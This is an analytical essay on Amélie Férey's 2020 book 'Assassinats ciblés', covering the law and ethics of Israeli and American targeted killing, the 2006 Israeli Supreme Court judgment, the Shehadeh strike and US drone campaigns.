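# Amélie Férey's "Assassinats ciblés: critique du libéralisme armé" (2020): targeted killing by liberal democracies

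## The book, its argument and its reception

Targeted killing is a state's planned killing of a specific person who is not in its custody. Many states do it, some secretly, but Israel and the United States stand out because they defend it as policy. In *Assassinats ciblés: critique du libéralisme armé* (2020), the French political scientist Amélie Férey asks how liberal democracies came to present this practice as normal, legal, effective and moral when they had once condemned it as political assassination, the killing of a public figure for political ends. The subtitle's "armed liberalism" refers to liberal states that use lethal force and defend it in liberal terms.

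CNRS Éditions published the book in June 2020, in the series "Guerre et stratégie", with a preface by the philosopher Frédéric Gros. The 364-page book reworks a doctoral thesis that Férey defended at Sciences Po in Paris in February 2018, supervised by Astrid von Busekist and Ariel Colonomos, according to Ifri's biographical page *Amélie FÉREY*. The project began with a master's dissertation, *Justifier les assassinats ciblés aux Etats-Unis et en Israël* (2013). The key word in the title changed from "justifying" in the dissertation to "judging" in the thesis and "critique" in the book.

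Férey headed the defence research unit at Ifri, a Paris think tank, from 2021 to 2026. She now directs data projects and institutional relations at IRSEM, the strategic research institute of the École militaire (IRSEM, *Dr. Amélie FEREY*). Her later work also covers the use of AI to select targets.

### The word and the law

Unlike "targeted killing", its usual French equivalent, "assassinat ciblé", implies illegality, because an *assassinat* is by definition a crime. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a scholar then working at the French foreign ministry, rejected the French term for that reason in *Les éliminations ciblées sont-elles légales?* (2016), an article for the magazine *Défense & Sécurité internationale*. He preferred "élimination ciblée", which leaves the question of legality open.

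Férey keeps the word "assassinat", and Emil Archambault's review of the book, *Tuer en démocratie* (2021), gives the fullest published account of her reasons. Until the seventeenth century the term referred to tyrannicide and other attacks on established power. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries it was associated with terrorist movements that fought the state. Férey sees the modern policy as states taking over a technique that their opponents had used against them, and a neutral word would obscure that history. Her choice is also less polemical than it looks in English. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that most French speakers say "assassinat ciblé", and the French text of a United Nations report on armed drones (2020) uses the expression.

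Governments have their own reasons for distinguishing targeted killing from assassination. According to a 2007 French definition on the IRSEM website, the English word "assassination" suggests treacherous means and normally refers to the killing of political figures. Some researchers don't make the distinction. In *Assassination*, Lledo-Ferrer and van Puyvelde (2020) examined six killings since 2010 by both democratic and authoritarian regimes, and called them all assassinations.

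Whether a particular killing is lawful depends first on whether it takes place in an armed conflict. If it does, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies. According to Jeangène Vilmer, this law requires that the target be a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, that the strike be necessary, that the force be proportionate, and that the attacker take every precaution to spare civilians. Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies, and the state may kill only to protect life and only when it cannot stop the threat by other means, such as capture. If a man plans bombings from his flat, an army at war with his organisation may be allowed to kill him in his sleep, while a police force would have to try to arrest him.

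Most targets wear no uniform, so whether they can lawfully be attacked depends largely on whether they are directly participating in hostilities. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts conduct as direct participation only if it threatens a sufficient degree of harm, causes that harm directly, and helps one side in the conflict at the expense of the other. Someone who fires a rocket meets all three conditions, but someone who cooks for the rocket crew does not, and lawyers disagree about many of the people in between.

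The rule of proportionality protects bystanders by forbidding attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It sets no numerical threshold, and commanders must compare harm and advantage without a common unit.

### How Férey builds the argument

Férey interviewed more than 40 people in Israel, the United States and France, but her method is mainly genealogical: she traces how "targeted killing" became a category of its own. Archambault reports that she gives the practice three ancestors, namely political assassination, strategic bombing and preventive defence. What each contributed is fairly easy to infer. Assassins picked out a particular person. Strategic bombing made it ordinary to strike from the air at places far behind any front. Preventive defence let a state act against an attack that had not yet begun. Férey concludes that targeted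 killing is "a change in the way of war" and no marginal oddity. (The publisher's summary of *Assassinats ciblés* opens with the claim that states now make war mainly by drone, which sits badly with Férey's own insistence that the weapon is not the point.)

The book's most important distinction is between justification and legitimation. Férey uses "justifying" a killing to mean showing that it fits existing legal norms, and "legitimating" it to mean presenting it to the public as good and necessary. She argues that a liberal state needs to do both, since liberalism requires limits on the executive and a public explanation from those in power of what they do. Markus Gunneflo's *Targeted Killing: A Legal and Political History* (2016), the book's nearest English counterpart, covers the same two countries but concentrates on changing interpretations of international law, which in Férey's terms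 is the history of justification alone.

Recent events suggest that states can legitimate a killing before they have justified it. On 28 February 2026 a US-Israeli strike killed Iran's head of state, Ali Khamenei, and the two governments defended it in moral rather than legal terms, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional and international law. The same commentary holds that the norm against assassination had survived earlier breaches because states either hid their part or claimed an exemption such as self-defence, and so conceded that the act needed an excuse.

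The shift was visible before 2026. President Joe Biden called Israel's killing of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024 a measure of justice. Analysts cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *How are targeted killings different from assassinations* (2024) pointed out that under the laws of war, justice is not sufficient grounds for killing. Trenta, Archambault and Duroy trace the change to the long effort by several states, chiefly Israel and the United States, to make such strikes look compatible with international law. They argue that a government can now openly claim an "assassination" with little fear of international repercussions. If they are right, the legal argument worked so well that states can partly do without it. Férey's two terms describe that outcome, although her book predates it.

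Férey distinguishes sharply between operations that a government acknowledges, and so defends by appeal to the rule of law, and those that secret services carry out abroad without official recognition. The two coexist, so legitimation is only partial, and a state that makes an elaborate public case for some killings may say nothing about others.

### Four ways of defending it

Férey sorts the public defences of targeted killing into four discourses that work together: traditionalist, legal, consequentialist and substantial. These correspond roughly to the claims that targeted killing is normal, lawful, effective and morally good.

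The traditionalist discourse presents targeted killing as a respectable state practice. Férey responds by tracing the genealogy of the distinction between targeted killing and political assassination. Israel and the United States define political assassination as illegitimate and, by contrast, targeted killing as something a government may order. The two categories took shape together, and targeted killing owes much of its acceptability to this contrast. The practice is therefore hard to defend as customary, since the states that use it recently drew the distinction that makes it respectable.

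Israel and the United States make different claims in the legal discourse on targeted killing, whose main text is the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment. Israel claims an exclusive jurisdiction based on the particular situation of its conflict with the Palestinians, while the United States claims a universal one. Férey objects that both translate a moral disagreement into legal terms, and that people then take whatever the lawyers have found lawful to be right. A lawyer could reply that societies have law partly because moral disputes would otherwise never end. But Férey's objection does not depend on the lawyers having reasoned badly, because even a correct finding of lawfulness leaves open whether a state ought to use the permission.

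Consequentialists defend targeted killing by its results. Férey wants to question effectiveness as a "metacriterion", an unstated standard that governs all the others. A critic who argues that killing leaders does not reduce attacks seems to accept that the killings would be acceptable if they did. The debate then concerns data and technique instead of the political decision to kill.

This is a shrewd observation about how such debates go, but it proves less than it might seem to. Someone can treat effectiveness as necessary without treating it as sufficient. A killing that achieves nothing cannot be necessary, so evidence of failure counts against the practice on almost any moral view. Férey herself argues that targeted strikes strengthen the states on whose territory they fall, contrary to the common argument that they weaken them, because the strikes remove challengers to the sovereign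 order and reaffirm the state's monopoly on violence. She finds this clearest where the host government has openly or tacitly given permission. She must therefore be objecting to the priority that officials give to results, since she plainly thinks results are worth studying.

The substantial discourse is the claim that targeted killing agrees with the substance of liberal values. According to Archambault, Férey turns from analysis to her most fundamental critique in this last part of the book. Férey argues that the spread of targeted killing forces liberals to reconsider what their values mean. She proposes to judge the practice against a "democratic ethos" that consists of the rule of law, openness to public debate, and a separation of powers that restrains excess.

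### Contradiction or tension

All four objections rest on the thesis that targeted killing results from political choices that, in Férey's words, "could have been not made". The discourses of legitimation obscure these choices, and the alternatives that were rejected, by presenting each killing as necessary.

Férey's thesis conflicts with a well-known line of criticism. In *The Liberal Way of War* (2009), Michael Dillon and Julian Reid argue that this violence is part of liberal rule. They see liberal government as a form of biopolitics, or power over the life of populations, which polices ways of living and kills to protect the life it promotes. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues similarly that targeted killing expresses a form of power he calls the manhunt. For these writers, targeted killing is normal behavior for a liberal state. According to the English version of the review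 in La Vie des idées, Férey instead sees tensions within liberalism that officials and lawyers resolve by argument and could have resolved differently.

Her two cases, Israel and the United States, cannot show that a liberal state might have refused the policy, because both adopted it. Better evidence for contingency is that both states had treated assassination as illegitimate before they made an exception. Other democracies provide a little more evidence. When Jeangène Vilmer wrote in 2016, France had not yet armed its Reaper drones, and he advised it to adopt a much narrower policy than the American one if it did, striking only identified leaders who posed an imminent and demonstrable threat. But Britain had already used armed drones to kill two of its own citizens near Raqqa in August 2015. Dillon and Reid could answer that such differences are matters of degree, and that a liberal state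 which avoids this kind of killing will practise another.

It is more defensible to read the democratic test as exposing a tension with liberalism than a contradiction. If there were a contradiction, no targeted killing could pass the test, but each part of it can be met to a degree. A government that published its criteria, let parliament debate them and submitted its strikes to a court would satisfy much of the ethos while continuing to kill. A flat prohibition would have to come from the rule of law, specifically the principle that the state may not kill a suspect without trial. But that principle binds fully only outside armed conflict, so the answer would again depend on whether there is a war, and Férey objects that the legal discourse replaces the moral question with legal questions of this kind. The tension reading is also closer to Archambault's wording, in which the test casts doubt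 on the compatibility of targeted killing with a liberal state but does not refute it.

A harder challenge comes from the political scientist Mathias Delori, whose *Ce que vaut une vie* (2021) deals with air strikes and torture in the war on terrorism. According to Pomarède's *La guerre contre le terrorisme et les dérives de la violence libérale* (2022), Delori argues that Western forces reconcile peaceful values with large-scale violence through the very norms meant to limit it. They regard their force as proportionate, lawful and without intent to harm civilians, and they compensate bereaved families, which acknowledges the victims' humanity to a small degree. Even the American officials who authorised torture after 2001 reasoned in this way, with lawyers arguing that interrogators who did not intend excessive suffering were not torturing. If Delori is right, stronger law and fuller debate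 might make killing easier to accept without making it rarer. Férey's test relies on law and debate to restrain killing, and only the record of particular programmes can show whether they do.

### Reception

The book appears to have drawn little published response, and Archambault's is the only full review that is easy to find. It came out in French on 27 September 2021 (the PDF misprints the year as 2020, but a footnote cites a news report from August 2021) and in English, as *Liberal Democratic Killing*, in January 2022. Pomarède's article belongs to the same French debate, but it reviews Delori and a book on the United Nations by Alice Martini and does not assess Férey.

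Archambault reviews the book favourably, finding Férey's demonstration that targeted killing results from choices convincing, praising the detail of the legal chapters, and recommending the book to specialists and students. Archambault also thinks that the book's breadth leaves it short of some nuance, notably on how talk about technology and the use of air power helped to make assassination acceptable, and that the interviews stay in the background. Férey presents the testimonies she collected as the book's original contribution, but Archambault notes that only about 15 of the more than 40 interviews are cited explicitly, and considers the theoretical and historical framework the real contribution.

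The gap matters more for some of Férey's claims than for others. Speeches, court judgments and official memoranda are enough to show how governments defend a policy in public. But a historian needs evidence from people who were present to show that officials were presented with alternatives and rejected them, and more of the interviews would have helped with this.

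## Israel's killing policy and the 2006 Supreme Court judgment

Israel had been killing chosen enemies for decades before it admitted to having a policy of doing so. In *Rise and Kill First* (2018), the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman counts about 500 such operations before the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000 and lasted until about 2005. Israeli governments had mostly kept silent about them. On 9 November 2000, Israeli helicopters fired missiles at the car of Hussein Abayat, a Fatah militia commander, near Bethlehem, killing him and two women nearby. This time the army announced the killing, which it could hardly have denied, since the attack came from helicopters and the Palestinians had none.

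The army had treated earlier Palestinian unrest as a matter for policing, under which soldiers would have had to arrest Abayat if they could. To defend strikes like the one on him, its lawyers now called the uprising an "armed conflict short of war", so that they could apply the more permissive rules of war. Daniel Reisner, who headed the army's international law department when the uprising began, told Haaretz in 2009 that Israel had invented the legal thesis behind targeted killing and had to push it before others accepted it.

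The Supreme Court rejected a first challenge in January 2002. The judges said only that they would not interfere in the army's choice of means, though Jeangène Vilmer describes the ruling as a finding that the killings complied with Israeli law. A week later the army's chief lawyer set three conditions for a killing: the Palestinian Authority had ignored a request to arrest the man, Israel could not arrest him itself, and the purpose was to prevent an attack, not to take revenge.

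Counts of the dead differ. Jeangène Vilmer gives about 80 suspects and 50 civilians killed in the first two years, and nearly 300 suspects and 150 civilians by 2005. In *The Israeli Supreme Court Rules on "Targeted Killings"* (2006), the lawyer Joanne Mariner cites lower totals from local human rights groups, with 210 suspected militants and 129 civilians killed by the end of 2006. By all of these counts, at least one civilian died for every two suspects.

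Two human rights groups filed the petition that led to the 2006 judgment, HCJ 769/02, in January 2002. The most notorious of these strikes, which killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh, came that July and led to a separate petition, HCJ 8794/03. Archambault is therefore wrong to write that the judgment arose from an air strike with a one-ton bomb, which must mean the Shehadeh strike. Archambault cites two pages of Férey's book for this claim, so the error could be either Archambault's or Férey's.

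### What the Court decided

In *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, the Israeli Supreme Court considered whether the state breaks the law by killing people who plan, launch or commit terrorist attacks, given that the strikes sometimes also kill bystanders. Aharon Barak, the Court's recently retired president, wrote the judgment of 14 December 2006, and Dorit Beinisch and Eliezer Rivlin concurred. The government argued that the matter was not for judges to decide. Barak disagreed, reasoning that when a state may take a life is a legal question even if the answer affects security.

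Barak first held that Israel and the armed organisations in the West Bank and Gaza were in a continuous international armed conflict. That term usually means a war between states, but he applied it because the fighting crossed Israel's borders. The law of war therefore applied, including the law of occupation, with human rights law filling any gaps.

The government also wanted the Court to recognise a class of "unlawful combatants", people whom an army may attack at any time, like soldiers, but who have none of a soldier's rights when captured. Barak found no such class in existing law. A Hamas fighter who wears no uniform and ignores the laws of war is not a combatant, and anyone who is not a combatant is a civilian. An army may attack civilians, including such fighters, only "for such time" as they directly participate in hostilities. The phrase comes from a 1977 treaty that Israel has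 not joined, but Barak treated the rule as customary international law, which binds every state.

Barak interpreted the exception for direct participation to cover more than pulling a trigger. It also includes gathering intelligence for an attack, driving ammunition to the place where it will be used, and planning or ordering an attack. It does not include selling food or medicine to fighters, giving them money or spreading their propaganda. Someone who takes part once and then breaks away regains full protection, but someone who has made an armed organisation their home does not regain it between attacks, because Barak treated rest between attacks as preparation for the next one.

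Jeangène Vilmer accepts the Court's wider reading of "direct", since those who order attacks are no less responsible than those who carry them out. He objects to its wider reading of time because it allows an army to strike people for belonging to a group rather than for what they are doing, and membership is hard to prove when the organisation keeps no formal record of it. This is a serious objection, but he also measures the 2006 judgment against criteria that the International Committee of the Red Cross published only in 2009. Those criteria also let an army attack members of an armed group between operations if their continuous function is to fight, so on this point Barak was less of an outlier than the comparison implies.

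Before attacking a target who falls within the exception, the army must have well-verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it carries the burden of proof. It may not kill if a less harmful means is available, which usually means arrest, interrogation and trial. Barak drew this duty mainly from Israeli domestic law. He thought it most practical where the army controls the territory, and he did not require soldiers to run extreme risks to make an arrest. The strike must also be proportionate. After each attack, an independent body must investigate whether the army identified the right person and how it carried out the strike, with compensation for innocent victims in suitable cases.

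To illustrate proportionality, Barak imagined a sniper firing from a porch. Soldiers may shoot back even if they hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. He concluded that targeted killing is neither always lawful nor always unlawful. Keller and Forowicz (2008) object that the Court still started from an assumption of legality. They would have treated killing as an exception to the protection of civilians, which the state must establish in each case. Barak's burden of proof partly does this, but army officers decide whether they have met it, and a court can review their decision only afterwards.

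### The bomb on Salah Shehadeh's house

Shortly before midnight on 22 July 2002, an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza City where Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, was staying. The bomb killed Shehadeh, his wife Layla, their 15-year-old daughter Iman, another Hamas man, and people in surrounding buildings. Al Mezan (2011), a human rights organisation in Gaza, counts 13 dead besides Shehadeh, including eight children. According to a dpa report carried by Trend, the dead included his wife, his daughter and 13 other civilians. Both sources put the number of injured at about 150.

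A government commission reported on the strike in February 2011. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission* is the official summary of its report. The commission assessed the strike against the principles of the 2006 judgment, although the strike had taken place four years earlier.

There is little doubt that Shehadeh planned and directed deadly attacks, as the commissioners found, which makes him a direct participant on Barak's definition even while asleep at home. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, had studied him for a long time and knew whom it was hitting. It knew much less about the neighbours, because it had only a few days to learn who lived in the garage and huts beside the house, where most of the civilians died. The commissioners called the resulting intelligence incomplete, unfocused and inconsistent. Strictly,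 though, Barak's demand for solid information concerns the target's identity and activity, so a strike can satisfy it completely even if the planners barely know who is sleeping next door.

Israeli planners considered other places, methods and weapons that might have caused less harm, including striking Shehadeh while he was on the move. They dropped these options because success was uncertain, because he kept changing houses, or because a ground operation in a crowded city would endanger soldiers and residents. These reasons make a plausible case against arrest but a weaker one for the one-ton bomb, which the planners chose to guarantee his death. They had already called the strike off twice because his daughter was in the house. The deputy head of the Security Agency and the army's deputy chief of staff were the most senior of those who voiced objections, reservations or hesitations about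 the final plan. The record supports Férey's thesis about political choice better than general argument can, because it shows that officials had alternatives and that some of them expressed doubts about the option chosen.

The commissioners found the civilian harm disproportionate "in hindsight". Most of the senior officials involved told them that they would have cancelled the operation had they foreseen the result. But the legal test depends on the harm commanders expect, and the commissioners accepted that these commanders had expected a proportionate number of deaths. They therefore did not find the operation illegal on this ground. The weakness of this rule is that commanders may expect less harm when they do not know who is nearby. Only a strict duty to find out can correct for this, and the commissioners did recommend that the Security Agency collect more intelligence on bystanders.

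The commission seems to fall short of the independent inquiry that Barak required. The state agreed to it only during the hearings on the Shehadeh petition, five and a half years after the strike, and the commission took another three years to report. Its first chairman was a former chief lawyer of the army. According to Friedman's *'Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel'*, a retired Supreme Court judge, Tova Strasberg-Cohen, took over after the chairman's death and sat with a reserve general and a former agent of the Security Agency, which had chosen the target. The victims' representatives refused to appear.

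The commissioners found no suspicion of a crime and recommended no measures against anyone, citing, among other reasons, the many years that had passed. Yesh Gvul, a movement of Israeli soldiers who refuse certain orders, was one of the petitioners and called the report a whitewash. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Israel's Al-Daraj Commission Illustrates Long-Standing Institutionalisation of Impunity* (2011) accused Israel of shielding suspected war criminals. The commission's procedural recommendations were sensible: a transcript of every deliberation, stronger legal advice, and a rule that serious dissent among officials must reach the ministers who decide.

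### Restraint or licence

The judgment only partly supports Férey's reading that Israel claims an exception tied to its own conflict. Barak relied on local facts, above all a long conflict and a military occupation, but he applied a rule of customary international law, and any government can cite his reading of it. The duty to arrest where possible rests mainly on Israeli law, so a foreign government could adopt the judgment's wide definition of a target without accepting that duty.

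Férey's other complaint is that legal debate turns a moral dispute into a question of legality. Trenta and Avramov describe a similar habit among scholars, who have often tried to separate controversial "assassination" from the more "aseptic" targeted killing. The Shehadeh commission illustrates Férey's complaint. It undertook to examine the strike by moral and ethical criteria as well as legal ones. It concluded that the balance had failed and that many people had died as a result, but also that targeted killing "was and continues to be a lawful tool". Its mandate did not cover whether Israel ought to keep using targeted killing, and no one else was responsible for examining that question. Still, the petitioners went to court because no other institution would make the government answer them, so the legal debate also helped the moral one continue.

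Gunneflo gives the law an even larger role. He argues that a liberal constitutional state is under a "compulsion of legality", meaning that it must be able to tell lawful targeted killing from extra-legal assassination, and that its killings become "targeted killing" only once it has built a legal case for them. His 2014 doctoral thesis, *The Life and Times of Targeted Killing*, describes law and killing as having shaped each other over a long period, so that the law both restrains and licenses the practice. A contributor to a Völkerrechtsblog symposium on the book applies this to the Court using the philosopher Walter Benjamin's distinction between making law and preserving it. The judges made law by claiming authority over "civilians who constitute unlawful combatants", and they preserved the state's existing power by keeping targeted killing available.

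Defenders of judicial review would say that this underrates the restraint the Court imposed. Between January 2002 and December 2006 the Court went from refusing to interfere to imposing conditions, and it denied the government the legal category it had asked for. The Shehadeh commissioners wrote that the judgment had a "decisive impact" on officials, that targeted killings had become much rarer, and that no later operation had had a similar outcome. These claims are somewhat overstated. The end of the uprising would have reduced the killings anyway. And on 1 January 2009 an Israeli bomb struck the home of Nizar Rayan, a Hamas leader in Gaza, killing him, his four wives and eleven of his children; the army said that the house held weapons. The judgment probably improved procedure, but there is little sign that it stopped commanders from attacking leaders in homes full of people when they thought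 the target important enough.

### Killings that Israel does not acknowledge

Férey distinguishes the killings that Israel admits, discussed so far, from the secret services' unacknowledged killings abroad, which in her view express an idea of sovereign power outside the law. Bergman instead tells one continuous story, from the Zionist underground before 1948 to the drones of recent years, in which the same agencies and often the same people carry out both kinds.

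On the night of 30 July 2024, Israel killed Fuad Shukr, a Hezbollah commander, in Beirut and announced it that evening. A few hours later, an explosion in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political wing, and Israel said nothing. Barak's conditions could not be applied to Haniyeh's killing, because nobody can hold an independent inquiry into an operation that the state does not admit to.

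In December 2024 Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said publicly that Israel had killed Haniyeh, but he said it as a threat to other enemies and offered no legal argument. Férey treats acknowledgement and legal defence as going together, but this case shows that a government can acknowledge a killing without defending it legally. Her distinction works well for describing how a government presents a killing, but the continuity Bergman describes is the better guide to who orders killings and why.

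### Whether it works

Two statistical studies of the second intifada found little evidence that the killings reduced attacks. In *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?* (2006), Mohammed Hafez and Joseph Hatfield compared Israeli killings with the rate of Palestinian attacks from September 2000 to June 2004, using time lags to catch delayed effects. Killings might lower the rate by frightening militants, disrupting their organisations or removing skilled people, or raise it by provoking revenge. The study found no significant effect in either direction.

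*What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (2005), by Edward Kaplan, Alex Mintz, Shaul Mishal and Claudio Samban, models the rate of suicide bombings as depending on the "stock" of available terrorists. Arrests and killings shrink the stock, and recruitment refills it. Fitted to the data, the model implied that killing suspects brought in enough recruits to increase the bombings, and that preventive arrests were mainly responsible for their decline. Neither study is conclusive, because Israel chose when to strike, often when it expected an attack, and was also reoccupying West Bank cities and building a barrier in those years. Statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the killings from these other factors.

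Later killings also had mixed results. Michigan Public (2025) describes Haniyeh as one of Hamas's more moderate leaders, and more open to a ceasefire. His successor was the hardliner Yahya Sinwar, whose death in October 2024 the Israeli prime minister called the "beginning of the day after Hamas". Almost a year later, Hamas was still fighting. Hezbollah grew much stronger under Hassan Nasrallah after Israel killed his predecessor in 1992. *The Strategy of Targeted Killing Against Terrorism*, published by the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, credits the 2024 killings of Nasrallah and other commanders with weakening Hezbollah and helping to bring about a ceasefire, but acknowledges that the damage from such killings has sometimes far outweighed the expected benefits.

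Férey objects that asking whether the killings work already concedes too much, and her objection closely fits some of this literature. *The Assassinations in Beirut and Tehran*, published by INSS, a security institute in Tel Aviv, gives numbered lists of the advantages and disadvantages of killing Shukr. The advantages include the message it sent to Nasrallah about his organisation's vulnerability, and the disadvantages include the risk of a wider flare-up. This kind of analysis offers tactical advice and assumes that the killing is permissible.

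Férey objects that talk of effectiveness keeps rejected alternatives from being reconsidered. This objection applies less to Kaplan and colleagues, who also compared killing with arrest. Their comparison bears on the policy's legality too, because Barak forbade killing where a less harmful means would do. If arrests did more to stop the bombings, some of the killings were unlawful under the Court's conditions as well as ineffective, at least where soldiers could have made the arrest.

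Her objection is more convincing when it concerns what researchers count. Both studies measure success by attacks on Israelis, which leaves out the bystanders killed in the strikes. Kaplan and colleagues did include Palestinian civilian deaths in their model, but as a possible cause of recruitment, and they found no such effect. An official could read that result as showing that killing bystanders does not harm Israel's security, but it has no bearing on whether killing them was wrong.

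## The American campaign: raids, drones and killing at a distance

Férey opens her book with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. On the night of 1 May 2011, American navy commandos flew by helicopter to a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and shot him dead. They also killed one of his sons, his courier, the courier's brother and the brother's wife. President Barack Obama had not told the Pakistani government about the raid. His attorney general, Eric Holder, defended it as the lawful killing of an enemy commander and said that the commandos would have accepted a surrender.

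Férey cites the raid as evidence that equating targeted killing with armed drones, as is usually done, is a "misleading association", a phrase that La Vie des idées quotes from the book. She accepts that the practice became more popular as drones became available, but sees the act as what is new about it, rather than the weapon. The planning of the raid supports her, since the other options, according to Jeangène Vilmer's *An Ideology of the Drone*, were a drone, a bomber and a cruise missile. He thinks Obama chose commandos so that they could collect bin Laden's files, confirm his identity and remove the body, rather than to spare bystanders.

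### The legal case

American presidents have banned assassination since 1976. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church had exposed Cold War plots against foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of Congo, and recommended a law making such killings a crime. According to Just Security's *Khamenei's Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* (2026), President Gerald Ford headed off the law by issuing an executive order against "political assassination". Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political", and Ronald Reagan renewed the ban in 1981 in Executive Order 12333, which is still in force. None of the three orders defined assassination. Because the ban is an order, not a statute, a president can override it at any time (Washington Monthly, 2026).

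Presidents have rarely needed to set aside the ban on assassination, because their lawyers kept narrowing it. When American aircraft bombed Muammar Qaddafi's compound in Libya in 1986, officials described the target as a command centre, and the government lawyer Abraham Sofaer argued that an act of self-defence could not be an assassination. In 1989 an army lawyer, Hays Parks, applied the same reasoning to terrorists. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed every place where Saddam Hussein might have been. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later said, "We don't do assassinations," but he conceded that they had hoped to kill him.

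Most of the argument for targeted killing was therefore available before September 2001, yet the United States still criticised Israel for the practice. In July 2001 its ambassador in Tel Aviv, Martin Indyk, condemned the Israeli strikes as extrajudicial killings. This history fits Férey's account of how the categories of permitted and forbidden killing took shape together, since each time American lawyers permitted a new kind of killing, they narrowed the forbidden category.

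Within days of the attacks of 11 September, Congress authorised the president to use force against those who had planned or aided them and those who harboured the planners. The authorisation names no country and has no end date. Successive administrations extended it to al-Qaeda's "associated forces", some of which did not exist in 2001, and claimed to be in an armed conflict with the organisation's members even when they crossed borders. They would strike in another country if its government consented, or if they judged it unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Israel had based its argument on the particular circumstances of its own conflict, but the American reasoning could be applied in any country. This is presumably what Férey means when she says that the United States claims a universal jurisdiction.

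The government also relied on self-defence, which on the usual view requires an attack that is under way or about to happen. In a white paper that leaked in February 2013, Justice Department lawyers set three conditions under which officials may kill an American citizen who is a senior al-Qaeda leader abroad: a high official has judged that the person poses an imminent threat, capture is not feasible, and the strike complies with the laws of war. But they held that a threat can be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. They reasoned that al-Qaeda plots continually and the government may not learn of each plot in time, so a leader who has recently helped with such plots and has not renounced them remains an imminent threat.

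This argument has some merit, because waiting until a bomber sets out may mean waiting too long. Still, it allows a threat to be called "imminent" even when no attack is about to happen. The Israeli Supreme Court did much the same when it treated a fighter's rest between attacks as preparation for the next one, but it also claimed the power to review the killings. American judges have not claimed that power, and they dismissed lawsuits in 2010 and 2014 over Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda preacher whom a drone killed in Yemen in 2011. The American programme does worst on the separation of powers in Férey's democratic test, because officials of one branch defined the threat, picked the target and judged the result.

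### Precision

John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, praised the drone's ability to hit a military objective precisely while limiting harm to others. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, in *Théorie du drone* (2013), calls this a sophism because a missile can land exactly where the operator aims it and still kill the wrong person, just as a guillotine's accuracy does not help tell the guilty from the innocent. Jeangène Vilmer replies that a drone, unlike a guillotine, gathers information. It can watch a road for hours, film a man burying a bomb and strike him on the spot. In the Balkans in the 1990s, by contrast, American drones carried only cameras, so commanders had to send an aircraft to act on the pictures.

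The quality of that information depends on the people watching. Chamayou begins his book with the recorded conversation of a drone crew in Nevada who followed three vehicles through Afghanistan in February 2010. Over more than three hours, the crew saw the passengers stop to pray and took this as grounds for suspicion. An analyst reported children, and the pilot complained that people were quicker to mention children than guns. The crew concluded that the vehicles carried 21 men of fighting age with three rifles. Helicopters attacked the convoy, and within half an hour the crew could make out women and children among the survivors, one of them waving a cloth. Counts of the civilian dead range from 15 to 23. This was not a targeted killing in the strict sense, because nobody had selected these people beforehand, and the drone did not fire the first shots. But the weapons hit the intended vehicles,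 and the long surveillance seems to have made the crew more confident in their mistaken judgment.

The same weakness affects signature strikes, in which the attacker does not know who the targets are and chooses them because their behaviour fits a pattern. Software can now do some of this matching. In Pakistan the CIA moved from striking known leaders to striking groups of suspected militants. Jeangène Vilmer gives two examples from 2010: an attack on 17 men whom observers had seen running and doing push-ups, and another on a man who had twice met people in his car and had changed vehicles three times. He agrees with Chamayou that such strikes are indefensible, but he blames the policy rather than the drone, and he notes that the Americans cut their strikes in Pakistan from 122 in 2010 to 48 in 2012. "Targeted killing" is also a doubtful term for a strike on people the attacker could not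 identify.

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths differ widely. In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence published totals for strikes outside the main war zones, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, from January 2009 to the end of 2015. The report listed 473 strikes, which killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. For the same period the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a news organisation in London, counted between 380 and 801 civilian deaths, so even its lowest figure is more than three times the government's highest.

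The government said that it had intelligence outsiders lacked and that militants' propaganda had inflated the independent counts. Both claims may be true, but it published a single total for all countries and all seven years, so nobody could use it to check a disputed strike. Much of the gap probably comes from dead men whom no one could identify. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later cleared him. The government denied doing this in 2016. If it did so even in part, its figures would be least reliable for signature strikes, because it knew the least about the people it killed in them. Obama ordered annual reports of deaths from strikes, and President Donald Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019.

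Neither version of Archambault's review attributes an argument about precision to Férey. Her objection to the talk of effectiveness can be extended to precision, though, because a debate about whether missiles hit the right people can also leave the decision to kill them unexamined.

### Whether the weapon matters

Chamayou writes about a weapon in order to examine a policy. He takes this method from the philosopher Simone Weil, who advised students of war to look less at the ends the parties pursue than at the means they use, because the means shape the action. Chamayou quotes David Deptula, an American air force officer, who saw the drone's real advantage as projecting power without projecting vulnerability. An operator in Nevada can kill a man in Pakistan, who cannot strike back, and then drive home to his family. Chamayou argues that the fighting then stops being combat and becomes a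 manhunt, in which one side tracks and the other hides.

Jeangène Vilmer answers that Chamayou has attacked an American policy but presented his attack as a theory of the drone, which he compares to publishing a book on Russian cyberattacks as *A Theory of the Computer*. He notes that governments can also kill chosen enemies with snipers, car bombs or polonium, and that most drone flights are for surveillance. He also objects to the hunting image, because a hunted animal has done nothing to the hunter, whereas the state chooses a suspected terrorist for what he has done or might do. This last objection works for bin Laden but works badly for the men doing push-ups.

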